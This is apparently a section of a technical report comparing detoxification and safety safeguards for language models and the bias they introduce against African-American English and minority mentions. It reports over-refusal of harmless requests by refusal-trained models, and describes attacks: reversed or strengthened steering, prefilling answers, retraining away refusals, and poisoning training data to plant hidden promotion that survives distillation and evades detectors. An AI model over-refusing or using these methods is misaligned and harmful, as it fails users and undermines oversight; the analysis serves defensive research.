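The researchers detoxified the medium-sized GPT-2 in four ways. PPLM and GeDi steered each word during decoding. Filtering generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic. The fourth method, extra training on non-toxic text, did not change the decoder. All four methods used training data from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

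Xu, Pathak and colleagues used tweets as test texts. They took tweets in African-American English (AAE) from an existing collection that paired each one with a version in what they call White-aligned English, so the meaning stayed the same and only the dialect changed. AAE is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, which many African Americans use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives the example "She at the library studying", where standard English has "She is at the library studying." Xu, Pathak and colleagues also collected 1,000 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

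They measured perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token given the tokens before it))

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/62 would have a perplexity of 62. Unlike in the earlier trials, the detoxified model itself scored the texts, which were tweets written by people. A high perplexity on harmless tweets means the model assigns a low probability to this way of writing, so it will rarely write this way and may handle such writing badly in a prompt.

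| Tweets | GPT-2 alone | Extra training | PPLM | GeDi, weak setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Harmless, White-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Harmless, AAE | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Harmless, mentioning minorities | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

A good detoxifier would raise perplexity on toxic tweets and leave it unchanged on harmless ones. PPLM raised it 2.3-fold on toxic tweets, but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities and 2.1-fold on harmless White-aligned tweets. These factors apply to every token, so they compound. A harmless ten-token tweet became about two million times less likely if it mentioned minorities and about 1,700 times less likely if it was White-aligned.

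The evidence about dialect is weaker at these settings. PPLM raised perplexity on AAE 2.2-fold, barely more than on White-aligned English, and the other two methods also showed only small differences. Most of the gap in the table existed before detoxification, because GPT-2 alone had a perplexity about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English.

The dialect gap grew as the researchers strengthened GeDi. With GeDi's weight at 0, perplexity on African American English was 3.1 times that on White-aligned English. As they raised the weight towards 5, the ratio rose to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and then 384.5. The researchers used a weight of 0.3 for the table because GeDi's default of 30 made the perplexities almost infinite.

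Human raters saw a similar pattern in generated text. The researchers gave the models the first half of 50 tweets in each dialect and had them write the next 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. They found the text from all four methods less toxic, but more than 80% found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic. Quality was lower after AAE prompts on every measure, and relevance dropped most. Raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often after AAE prompts as after White-aligned ones. In one example, GeDi continued the White-aligned version of a story with an ordinary clause and the AAE version with a jumble of words about visitors.

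The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because there were only 50 prompts per dialect. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE may also misjudge whether a continuation is fluent or in the right style. They are less likely to misjudge whether the continuation changed the subject, so the drop in relevance is the most convincing of the human results.

### How a detoxifier learns to avoid a group

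Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled comments. It starts with people mislabelling dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined about 25,000 labelled tweets and found a correlation of 0.42 between how strongly a tweet's wording suggested African American English (AAE) and whether annotators had called it offensive. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) links the mislabelling to annotators' beliefs about race. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, annotators' own race made no difference to how they rated AAE posts.

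The second step can happen even when every label is correct. Hateful comments often name the group they attack, so the names of minorities appear disproportionately in text that annotators correctly label as toxic. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in HateXplain, a widely used collection of social media posts, where 85% of the sentences containing one of the study's neutral terms for a minority were labelled "hate speech".

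A classifier trained on such data learns both associations. When Sap and colleagues trained one on the 25,000 tweets, it mislabeled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of White-aligned ones. The decoder then applies what the classifier learned to every word it picks, so it steers away from the dialect and the names as well as the insults.

The reweighting formula shows how this happens. Suppose a model continues "The new neighbour comes from" with "Ashby" or "Milton", each with probability 0.50. People often insult Ashby online, so the name is four times as common in the rude comments that trained one guide as in the civil comments that trained the other. "Milton" is equally common in both. The ratio P+/P− is then 0.25 for "Ashby" and 1 for "Milton". The middle column repeats the probability of "rude" from the earlier example.

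| Strength α | "rude" after "The new neighbour was" | "Ashby" after "The new neighbour comes from" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 2 | under 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 3 | under 0.001 | 0.02 |

The town of Ashby disappears from this sentence even though nobody is insulting it. Almost all the benefit comes from the first increase in strength, when "rude" falls to 0.003. Further increases continue to remove Ashby, though hardly any rudeness is left.

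Each step has evidence behind it, but the 2021 audit did not test the whole chain by retraining the detoxifiers on corrected labels. Some of the damage came instead from training the detoxifiers on website comments and testing them on tweets, which would raise perplexity even if the labels were perfect. This mismatch explains why the detoxifiers also did damage to harmless White-aligned tweets, but it doesn't easily explain why PPLM did twice as much damage to tweets that mentioned minorities.

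### Turning the safeguard up as an attack

Xu, Pathak and colleagues studied a side effect of detoxification rather than an attack, so the security risk described here is an inference from their work. Someone who controls a detoxifying decoder could make a model treat groups differently by strengthening the detoxification. The toxicity score would improve, so an operator who monitored only that score would mistake the tampering for progress.

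An attacker who raised the detoxification strength would be harder to catch than one who reversed its sign, because reversing it would make the text ruder and worsen the toxicity score, while raising it looks like caution. The victims would see a writing assistant that changed the subject when they wrote in their own dialect, or a story generator whose characters were never gay. An operator who raised the strength after a complaint about one rude answer would do the same harm unintentionally.

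The attack is blunt because the guide's mistakes determine which groups suffer. A strong setting also makes text worse for everyone else, as the ratings of GeDi show, so users would probably complain. A patient attacker could use a moderate strength or tamper with the guide. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) describes data poisoning, in which attackers feed a classifier examples that teach it to treat harmless speech as toxic. If a decoder relied on that classifier, the attackers could choose which group it avoided.

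### Whether current classifiers still make these errors

The 2021 audit tested GPT-2 with methods from 2020, so its numbers don't apply to current systems. Recent studies have tested classifiers and safety filters without using them to steer a decoder. These studies can show whether the errors that caused the damage persist, but not how much damage those errors would do today.

The dialect error persists in at least some widely used tools. Ghimire ran 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets through toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on comments released by Jigsaw. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. The classifier flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets at every threshold between the extremes, so an operator could not remove the gap by changing the threshold. The test is limited because a program inferred the dialects, nobody checked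 that the tweets were harmless, and toxic-bert is an older model.

Classifiers that detect emotion have a similar problem, which matters because researchers often use emotional tone as a stand-in for bias. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one model's false positive rate was 25% on tweets with few features of African American English (AAE) and 60% on tweets with many. The best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE, and joy less often.

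Commercial moderation services differ widely in how they treat mentions of minorities. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five of them more than five million queries in 2024. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385. Perspective, by contrast, flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences across the ToxiGen sentences but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, which seldom use slurs. A decoder tuned to score well on Perspective could therefore still produce hateful text that is politely worded.

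Guard models are newer language models that judge whether a text is safe. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three of them and an ordinary toxicity classifier on harmless and hateful English sentences. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech on the surface, for example because they quoted an insult to object to it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing.

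| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The guard models missed far fewer hateful sentences than the older classifiers, but even the best guard model flagged a quarter of the harmless sentences. Error rates on ordinary text should be lower, because the test sentences were deliberately difficult and guard models are normally used to screen requests to a chatbot. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops a rival approach to moderation, but they published their code and each system's output.

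Models can misclassify even straightforward harmless sentences. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives an example in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two general-purpose models acting as moderators, flagged the sentence as harmful, while Gemma-2-9B did not.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, remain especially hard to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave eight current systems 300 posts that members of the communities concerned had labelled. No system reliably agreed with the labels, and all of them did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. The systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general-purpose models.

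Replacing one filter with another can also change what the decoder avoids. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between guard models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard's agreement was 0.34 with one other guard model and 0.30 with another. More than two thirds of its flags on sentences that simpler filters had passed were for privacy or intellectual property. A developer who used Llama Guard to steer a decoder away from insults might also steer it away from unrelated subjects.

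Evidence about reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a model's answers, is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on standard English material that a program had translated into African-American dialect. The models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting human preferences on the translations, and all 17 scored the translations lower than the originals. But on pairs written by people, nine models significantly preferred the dialect version and six significantly preferred the standard one. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a reaction to unnatural translations.

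### The end of Perspective

Many of these measurements rely on Perspective, which closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, stopped accepting new access requests after February and won't help users move to a replacement.

The closure ends a circular arrangement that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe. Researchers used Perspective to label training examples, to remove toxic text from training data and to grade the finished models. If Perspective wrongly treated a dialect as toxic, a model that learned to avoid the dialect would score better. Even the 2021 audit used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from its test sets. This probably also removed some harmless tweets about minorities that Perspective had misjudged, in which case the audit understates the damage.

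Before the closure, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Researchers can use the archive to check old results, but not to score a new model's output. They also can't use it to find out why Perspective made its errors, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training comments. The group has asked Jigsaw to release the labelling guidelines and the models.

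Switching to an open substitute doesn't remove the problem. Detoxify, the most widely used one, was trained on Jigsaw's comment datasets, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

### Repairing the guide and checking the result

Better labels address the cause most directly. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether AAE tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, workers said yes 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Such instructions cost almost nothing, but they can't correct labels that have already been collected. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

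Changing how the classifier learns has had mixed results. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) trained classifiers to ignore signs of dialect, which reduced false positives on AAE by 2.2 to 3.2%, a small improvement when the rate can reach 46%. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* reports that further training that took dialect into account made a model fairer on AAE without major new errors on other text. Explaining the issue in the prompt seems less promising. Chance and Chang gave models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

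Whichever repair a developer chooses, they should test the classifier separately on each dialect and count both false positives and false negatives. Making the classifier less sensitive would spare more harmless AAE tweets, but it would also let through more abuse aimed at people who write in AAE. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, warned that abuse detectors may discriminate against the groups that abusers target most.

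Such tests need more examples than developers might expect. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with a 10% error rate in every one of ten dialects or languages. With 100 examples of each, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points through chance alone. It takes about 200 examples of each to reliably detect one variety with an error rate 10 points above the rest, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

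A counterfactual check changes only the group in a sentence and compares the scores:

difference = score with the majority group's name − score with the minority's name

A negative result means the classifier rates the sentence as more hateful when it names the minority. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found an average of −0.24 for "gay", on a scale from 0 to 1. The check works only if the swap doesn't change the rest of the meaning. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in a sentence about Ramadan would change more than the group.

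The same idea can reveal when a decoder's safeguard is set too strong. An auditor would run prompts matched by group or dialect with the safeguard off and at several strengths, then compare how often the answers stay on the subject and how often they mention the group. People who speak the dialect should judge the answers, since an automatic score might repeat the guide's mistake. In the Ashby example, a toxicity score would show no problem at any strength, but counting how often the town appears would reveal one at the first step.

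## Comparisons of safeguards in training, in the decoder and on the finished text

A developer who finds that a detoxifying decoder avoids one town or dialect can weaken the safeguard or move the protection elsewhere. The developer can change the model's weights by filtering the training data or training the model further. A classifier can also score each finished answer, and the program can then block or replace the harmful ones.

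Training requires the most computation at the start. Raheem notes that training a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences typically occupies several processors for days, and only someone with access to the weights can do it. Afterwards, the model answers as quickly as before. A decoder rule or an output check doesn't change the weights but usually adds computation to every answer.

### Further training compared with steering

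In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tried to detoxify the small GPT-2 in five ways. Two methods trained the model further on about 150,000 web documents. The first used only non-toxic documents. The second used documents labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the researchers then put the non-toxic label before every prompt. The other three worked during decoding. A word filter set the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero, vocabulary shifting raised the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic text, and PPLM adjusted the model's hidden state before each word. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

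| Method | After non-toxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 47% | 87% |
| Training on non-toxic documents | 22% | 58% |
| Training with labels | 43% | 84% |
| Word filter | 42% | 81% |
| Vocabulary shifting | 39% | 79% |
| PPLM | 17% | 49% |

PPLM looks best partly because the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt from it, instead of 25. They sampled fewer because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for GPT-2. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a 17% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 10 would become 37% in 25. Prompts differ in risk, so the comparable figure lies between the two. Training on non-toxic documents may well have done better than PPLM here, and it clearly did in the later DExperts comparison, where PPLM had almost no effect.

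No method was failsafe. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that drew at least one extremely toxic continuation from every model they tested. Training, like steering, can also be used to make a model more toxic. When they trained GPT-2 on toxic documents rather than non-toxic ones, the probability of at least one toxic continuation after a non-toxic prompt rose from 47% to 77%.

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, also measured how each method affected the model's other abilities. For their own training method, they had the model generate text, scored it with Perspective, and trained the model on the less toxic half. They compared this with a word filter, DExperts and rejection sampling, which generates up to four continuations and returns the first non-toxic one, or the least toxic if all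 four fail. Rejection sampling is applied to complete continuations, so it is an output check, although the paper classes it as a decoding method.

| Method, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model | Prompts with toxic text in 25 tries | Perplexity | Accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 10.2 | 54.3% |
| Training on non-toxic web documents | 43% | 10.4 | 54.7% |
| Training on the model's own mild text | 37% | 11.2 | 54.4% |
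| Word filter | 56% | Infinite | 54.3% |
| Rejection sampling | 39% | 10.2 | 54.3% |
| DExperts | 18% | 19.9 | 46.2% |
| Own-text training and rejection sampling | 21% | 11.2 | 54.4% |
| Own-text training and DExperts | 14% | 20.2 | 44.9% |

DExperts removed the most toxicity of any single method, but it left the model slightly worse on both quality measures than an ordinary model a tenth of its size. Training and rejection sampling together came within three points of DExperts on toxicity and hardly affected quality. That combination is slow, however. Rejection sampling can quadruple the computation per answer, while DExperts triples it.

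The result for rejection sampling probably overstates its effectiveness, since Perspective was used both to choose the continuations and to score them. Perspective was also used to select the training text. Human raters scored continuations from 19 versions of the models, and their scores had a correlation of 0.97 with Perspective's. This supports the figures for training and for DExperts, but the raters saw no output from rejection sampling.

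Detoxification training became less effective as models grew. The same method reduced the share of prompts that drew toxic text by 27 percentage points for a model with 126 million parameters and by 16 points for one with 530 billion. Before detoxification, models of every size produced toxic text at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the toxicity came from their shared training data. Filtering that data before training would address the source, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to choose the right filter in advance and expensive to retrain after choosing a bad one.

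They also looked for the kind of damage to minorities that the 2021 audit had found. After training, perplexity on Wikipedia sentences rose by 9% to 10% for every gender and ethnic group they tested. These similar increases suggest that training didn't disproportionately affect text mentioning any one group, but they provide little evidence about dialect because Wikipedia is written in standard English.

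### Refusals that hold beyond the first words

A chat model's refusal is also a safeguard in the weights, and sampling can get past it by skipping the word "Sorry". How much harm follows depends on what the model does next. In the example of the cruel rhyme,

P(whole rhyme) = P("Roses") × P(rest of the rhyme, given "Roses")

Training can make the product small by reducing only the first factor. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly does this. When they compared chat models with their base versions, the probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Those few tokens can be enough to make a model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but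 I cannot".

To reduce the second factor as well, they trained Llama 2's chat version to refuse 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came at the start of the answer, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. For the rhyme, an answer of the second kind might run "Roses are red, my neighbour is I can't write that." They also trained the model on ordinary requests, paired with the answers it had given before this training, to preserve its behaviour elsewhere.

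| Attack | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|
| Varying temperature, top-k and top-p, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| The same, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Writing the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Writing the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

This is good evidence that weights can protect against a changed decoder, and the rhyme illustrates why. At temperature 2, "Roses" has a probability of 0.125, so a model that always finishes the rhyme once it starts would write the whole rhyme with that probability. Suppose deeper training makes the model break off nine times in ten at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the odds of breaking off fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the model finishes a quarter of the time, and the chance of the whole rhyme is 0.125 × 0.25, or about 0.03. The retrained model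 was only slightly less useful. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of a reference model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time.

Llama 2 is an old model, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as the standard method, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead deliberately concentrates the protection in one place, by having the model write an explicit decision about the request and then an answer that follows from it. The paper reports that changing the sampling settings no longer defeats the refusal. But because the decision controls the answer, an attacker who could write the decision might still change the answer.

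Refusal training also makes models refuse some harmless requests, and deeper training may not fix this. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces these mistaken refusals to wording that harmful training requests share with harmless ones. If most of the requests that a model learned to refuse began "Write a rhyme about my neighbour", it might also refuse to write a birthday rhyme. A detoxifier learns to avoid Ashby in a similar way, but the refusal mistake is in the model's weights, so an operator can't reduce its strength.

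### Whether training is the safer place

Against a changed temperature, training has the advantage over a removable decoder rule, since every decoder starts from the model's own probabilities.

The advantage is smaller against reweighting. Suppose training has cut the probability of "rude" after "The new neighbour was" from 0.10 to 0.01, with "helpful" at 0.66 and "quiet" at 0.33. The attacker uses the same guides as in the DExperts example.

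| Change to the decoder | "rude", original model | "rude", detoxified model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Reversed steering, α = −1 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Reversed steering, α = −2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The attacker only has to raise the strength of the reweighting. Howard and colleagues cite two studies in which reweighting drew harmful answers from safety-trained models without changing the models' weights. Those studies concerned refusals, so it is an open question how well a model trained to be less biased would withstand a decoder built to restore the bias.

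Someone who has the weights can also retrain them. Qi and colleagues trained the original Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples. After six small updates, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites work in which ten examples were enough. The version with deeper refusals did somewhat better in several of these tests but was still vulnerable.

Retraining on harmless data also weakened refusals, as it did in Fraser and colleagues' tests. After training on ordinary dialogue summaries, the same Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues devised a training method that resists changes to the first five tokens. With this method, the rate was 3.2% after training on the dialogue summaries and 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful examples. A company that lets customers retrain its models on its own servers could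 impose this method, but an attacker with a private copy of the weights would use ordinary training.

### Bias planted in the training data

An attacker may be able to plant a bias in a model's training data without tampering with the finished model. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) considers a dishonest contractor among the many people who write example answers for a model. It also tests what happens in distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher".

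The teacher was Gemma 2 9B, trained on 10,000 examples. In 25 of these, a summary of a product review recommended an invented shop called Gibble. The teacher then promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and never in other tasks. A student, Gemma 2 2B, learned from the teacher's answers and promoted Gibble in 76.9% of its summaries. The student's developer would not have seen the 25 examples. Both models scored about as well as clean models on general exams.

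Chaudhari and colleagues describe the student's higher figure as amplification, but results varied by 7 to 10 points between runs, so this test doesn't establish it. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers used 50 poisoned examples covering many tasks, then tested both models on tasks that neither had trained on. The teacher promoted Gibble in 5.6% of its answers and the student in 33.4%.

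Filters that look for odd text, bias detectors and language-model judges all failed to catch the attack reliably. To evade them, the researchers had one model rewrite each poisoned example until another model found little bias in it. Most of the tests used the advertisements. Others made a model suggest meat dishes when it summarised recipe reviews, or set children's poems in particular parts of the United States. None tested whether a model would describe one demographic group less favourably than another, though a contractor could attempt that the same way.

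A decoder that has not been tampered with does not remove a bias planted in the model. In the poisoned model, "Gibble" regularly ranked among the 64 most likely tokens, so a permissive truncation setting would keep it. Reweighting could suppress a brand name, but only if the operator knew which one. Further training may not help much either, since *Beyond Safe Data* cites evidence that deliberately planted hidden behaviours survive several kinds of safety training.

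### Adapters that attach to a model

An adapter is a small extra network that uses the main model's internal calculations. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, built adapters that a developer can update without retraining the main model. One kind produces its own logits, which the decoder mixes with the model's:

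new logit = λ × model's logit + (1 − λ) × adapter's logit

A second adapter classifies the request and turns on the first only if the request looks unsafe. Researchers at Apple tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without safety training. On one benchmark, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 15% to 74% with the adapters, compared with 66% after ordinary safety training. Its general conversation score fell from 7.07 to 6.89 with the adapters and to 6.37 after ordinary training. The adapters added less than 2% to the computation.

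These gains depend on who sets λ. At λ = 1 the adapter has no effect. The researchers keep λ between 0 and 1, but the formula also works above 1, where it steers the model away from the safe answers. If the adapter gave "rude" a probability of 0.02 and otherwise matched the model of wanted text in the DExperts example, setting λ to 2 would raise "rude" from the base model's 0.10 to 0.37. Running a model with such an adapter takes little more computation than running a safety-trained model, but an attacker can remove or reverse the adapter as easily as a decoder rule.

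### Checks on the finished text

A separate classifier does not depend on how the decoder picked the words, so it can catch harmful text that a manipulated decoder has produced. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) compared such classifiers with refusal training. They gave Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, as an attacker could by writing the opening or controlling the decoder, and recorded how often each safeguard stopped the answer. The first column gives this rate, averaged over four collections of requests. The other two show how often each safeguard refused or flagged harmless questions.

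| Safeguard | Stopped the harmful answer | Objected to exam questions | Objected to harmless questions that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary refusals | 0.4% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| Deeper refusal training | 56% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| The model asked to judge its own answer | 97% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model | 93% | 13.2% | 1.3% |

The checks caught far more than deeper training did, although the test favoured them. A guard model only had to recognise harm already in the text, while the retrained model had to break off within the next 50 tokens. Qi and colleagues' training examples broke off within 100 tokens, so 500 tokens was well beyond what the model had been trained on. Llama Guard also wrongly flagged exam questions, and a company using it might have to accept such false alarms in return for the protection.

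Zhang and colleagues also propose a check that runs while the model is answering. At intervals, the program inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a simple classifier uses the model's internal state at that point to judge whether the answer is harmful. The check stopped nearly all the harmful answers, with few false alarms. It needs access to the model's internals, so only whoever runs the model can use it, and they can also switch it off.

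If a guard model checks only the finished answer, the user may see harmful text before the check ends, unless the host holds the answer back until then. Howard and colleagues mention one solution, Constitutional Classifiers, which score the partial answer at every token and can stop it midway.

Guard models also need extra hardware and computation. When Howard and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 to screen requests before the model answered, the guard needed a second graphics processor and increased the typical waiting time by 4.5% to 18.7%. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a guard as large as the main model doubles the computation. Their classifier adapter needed less than 1% extra computation and was as good at detecting hate speech. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter scored 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for the full-size guard and 0.92 for a guard about the size of the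 adapter.

Even an accurate check struggles against many attempts. If the decoder produces harmful text with probability p and the check misses a share m of it, then

chance that one answer is harmful and gets through = p × m

With p = 0.10 and m = 0.05, the chance is 0.5% per answer and about 12% over 25 answers. If reversed steering raises p to 0.78, as in the example of the new neighbour, the chances rise to 3.9% and 63%. These figures assume that the attacker doesn't also steer towards text that the check misjudges.

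### Who runs the check

An output check still works after an attacker changes the decoder only if someone else runs the check. When a customer raises the temperature on a hosted service, the host's check still runs. A dishonest host can switch off its own check. A company that doesn't trust its host can check the returned text itself, but it can't add its own safeguard to the host's decoder. Someone running a model with open weights themselves can skip every check, but a website that receives the text can still screen it before publishing.

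Checking the finished text works for insults, which a classifier can recognise one text at a time. It can't catch the altered reference letters, because each one is acceptable on its own. Finding the bias in them takes an audit of many letters, and some may already have been sent by then.

Evidence on where to put a safeguard is weaker for bias than for toxicity and refusals. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods on ten models, targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession. A method that edited the weights lowered the stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs. Instructions in the prompt did so in 45%, and two methods that altered the model's hidden states did so in 42.5% and 35%. The method that scored 35% is called "logit steering", but it changes a layer inside the network, not the decoder, so these results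 can't be used to rank decoder rules.

The lead for weight editing is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the editor on examples from StereoSet, the same collection they used for the test, and counted any fall in the score as a success, even one past the ideal of 50. The side effects are more informative. Chand and colleagues used a score that combines fairness with coherence, and found a significant improvement on the targeted kind of bias in 20.6% of cases and significant harm on the other kinds in 31.5% of the evaluations.

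*BiasFreeBench* (2025) compared eight debiasing methods by the answers that models wrote, and found that instructions in the prompt generally worked better than training. Its explanation is that models tend to follow the text they are given over what they learned earlier, and that stereotypes are spread throughout the weights. Adding an instruction to the prompt takes little effort, but it can be removed as easily as a decoder rule. Training doesn't guarantee unbiased output either, since sampling settings still affected how biased Saito and colleagues' retrained models were.

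The table compares the three kinds of safeguard against each attacker. "Experiment" means researchers have tested the combination, often on only one or two models. "Argued" means the answer follows from how the safeguard works, not from a direct test.

| Attacker | Safeguard in the weights | Safeguard in the decoder | Check on the finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, or editor of a default settings file, who changes temperature or truncation | Experiment: most refusals survive, and more do with deeper training | Experiment: a refusal gate keeps nearly all refusals | Argued: still works if the host runs it |
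| Customer who writes the opening of the answer | Experiment: ordinary refusals collapse, and deeper training helps up to a point | Argued: a refusal gate never sees the model's own opening | Experiment: guard models catch over 90% of harmful answers |
| Product company that chooses which answers users see | Unknown | Unknown | Argued: misses bias that shows only across many answers |
| Person or host running open weights | Experiment: brief retraining removes refusals | Experiment: reversed steering increases toxicity | Argued: fails if the attacker runs it, and can work if the recipient does |
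| Someone who adds reweighting to a shared library | Experiment for refusals, which reweighting can overcome; unknown for debiasing | Argued: the altered code can skip the safeguard | Argued: separate software still catches insults but misses slight bias |
| Contractor who poisons the training data | Experiment: planted advertising persists and passes to a student model; unknown for social bias | Unknown | Experiment: bias detectors and model judges miss planted advertising |
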